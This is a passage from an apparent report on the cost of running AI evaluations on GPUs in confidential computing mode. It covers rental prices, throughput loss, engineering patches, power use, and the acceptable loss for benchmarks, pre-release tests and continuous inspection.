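The Google premium is a flat surcharge. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists $0.98 per hour for the GPU, plus small amounts for each virtual processor and gibibyte of memory, for a total of about $1.10 per hour for this machine. The ordinary price is from Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price*, last updated in April 2026. The Azure prices are from CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* (confidential) and *Standard NC40ads H100 v5* (ordinary).

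If confidential computing carries a price premium *m* and retains a fraction *k* of normal throughput, the cost of a fixed amount of work is multiplied by (1 + *m*)/*k*. A 10% premium and a 7% throughput loss therefore add about 18% to the cost, and the same loss with no premium adds about 7.5%.

Phala does not list an ordinary H200 beside its confidential one, so its premium is unknown. Its $3.50 is at the low end of the market even for unprotected machines:

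- $3.49 at Hyperbolic in July 2026, according to Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026), which also puts CoreWeave at $6.31;
- $4.59 at Jarvislabs, according to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026);
- $10.60 at Google Cloud, which lists an eight-GPU server at $84.81 per hour.

Hyperbolic and Jarvislabs both sell GPU time, so they have an incentive to choose comparisons that favor them. Still, the choice of provider clearly affects the cost more than the premium does. At Google's ordinary price, the 587-hour job would cost $49,800 instead of $16,400. H100 prices vary just as widely, from $1.49 to $6.98 in the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025).

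SemiAnalysis' cost figure for GLM-5, $0.59 per million tokens, is too low for this purpose. It assumes $1.22 per GPU-hour, which is the firm's modeled cost of owning and running the hardware, and it spreads the cost over prompt tokens as well as output tokens. At $3.50 per GPU-hour, the same test costs $1.70 per million prompt and output tokens combined, or $15.30 per million output tokens.

Phala's on-demand machines have a 24-hour minimum, so eight H200s cost at least $672. A test that normally takes 10 hours therefore costs the same with CC mode on, even if it takes twice as long. Renting by the month, at $2.56 per GPU-hour, is cheaper than renting on demand for jobs longer than about 534 hours, assuming a 730-hour month. At the monthly price, the 587-hour job would cost about $14,950, less than the on-demand price of the same job without any slowdown.

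### Costs that throughput does not show

Hopper's multi-GPU mode takes a whole server, so an evaluator whose model needs four H200s has to pay for eight. That doubles the cost per token unless a second copy of the model uses the other four. Running a second copy works for a benchmark, which can easily keep both busy, but not for a single agent.

**Engineering.** Nobody has published the cost of adapting an engine to CC mode. If patches raised the share of throughput kept from 68% to 93%, the example job would take 216 fewer hours and cost $6,000 less, so patching would roughly break even at 40 hours of an engineer's time, assuming $150 per hour. On a busy Hopper server that loses only about 14% without patches, the saving would be little more than $1,000, so patching might not pay for itself in one run. Patching also changes the software that both sides have to approve, so it should happen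 before the code review.

Eight H200s at $3.50 an hour each cost $28 per hour, even when idle. The 7% loss adds 41 hours to the example job, so leaving the server idle for two days while lawyers and engineers approve the code costs more than the loss does. The parties can avoid most of this idle time by reviewing the software and rehearsing with a small public model before they rent the large machine.

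**Electricity.** CC mode does not raise the GPU's power draw. When Asad and Grunseid served Nemotron-3-Super-120B to 64 users on a B200, the GPU drew 728 watts with CC mode off and 712 with it on. Dividing by throughput gives about 0.28 joules per token in both modes. With unpatched SGLang and Qwen3-8B, however, CC mode reduced throughput more than power, so each token took 29% more energy. Neither figure includes the CPU, which does the extra encryption.

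Electricity is a small part of the cost. Eight H200s running at their rated 700 watts for 587 hours would use about 3,300 kilowatt-hours, or about $330 at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rental price already includes this.

The driver reserves 700 MB of memory on each B200, or 5.6 GB across eight. For a model that needs 0.25 MB of KV cache per token, that much memory would hold about 22,000 tokens, less than one long request. The reservation matters mainly in comparisons between modes, because serving software sizes its cache as a fraction of the available memory.

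### How much loss is acceptable

The acceptable loss depends on whether money, time or capacity is scarce.

With a fixed budget, a throughput loss means fewer answers. The margin of error of an average score shrinks with the square root of the number of independent answers, so a loss *L* widens it by a factor of 1/√(1 − *L*):

| Throughput loss | Answers for the same money | Increase in margin of error |
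|---|---|---|
| 7% | 93% | 4% |
| 20% | 80% | 12% |
| 33% | 67% | 22% |
| 54% | 46% | 47% |

Losing up to about 20% of throughput would rarely change the conclusion of a benchmark with thousands of questions. Losing half is harder to accept, especially in a search for rare behaviour, because half as many attempts give roughly half the chance of seeing it.

Evaluations before a model's release face a deadline instead. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, explain that outside evaluators typically test development checkpoints at this stage, to find dangerous capabilities before the model reaches users. If the job normally takes *T*₀ hours and the evaluator has a window of *W* hours, the largest loss that still meets the deadline is

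*L* = 1 − *T*₀ / (*W* − *S*).

With an hour of loading, the 61-hour job can lose about 14% of its throughput and still finish in three days, or 49% and finish in five. A patched engine would comfortably meet the three-day deadline, but unmodified vLLM on Blackwell probably would not.

The evaluator can also spend more money to save time, by renting a second server and splitting the prompts. This doesn't help with a single long agent task, because each step depends on the one before. If an agent normally spends 30 hours generating text, it would need 65 hours at 46% of normal throughput, however many servers are available. A patched engine therefore matters most for agent evaluations with a deadline.

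In a continuous inspection regime, the limit is capacity. If a server is normally busy for a fraction *ρ* of the time, its backlog grows indefinitely once the loss exceeds 1 − *ρ*. A server that is normally busy 80% of the time would be busy 86% of the time with a 7% loss. It could absorb a loss of just under 20%, but queues would become long well before that point.

The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, or about 15 a year, according to Hurel and colleagues. The institute's computing needs are not public, but if each assessment took a billion output tokens at the H200 rate above, 15 assessments would occupy one server for 94% of a year with CC mode off. Finishing them within a year would take slightly more than one server with a 7% throughput loss, and slightly more than two with a 54% loss.

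At Phala's six-month price of $2.30 per GPU-hour, each extra server would cost about $161,000 a year. That would pay for a lot of engineering, and the same patches would serve every later assessment. A permanent regime should therefore aim for a loss below 10% and keep some spare capacity. For a one-off test, a larger loss is often acceptable because it avoids changing the engine.
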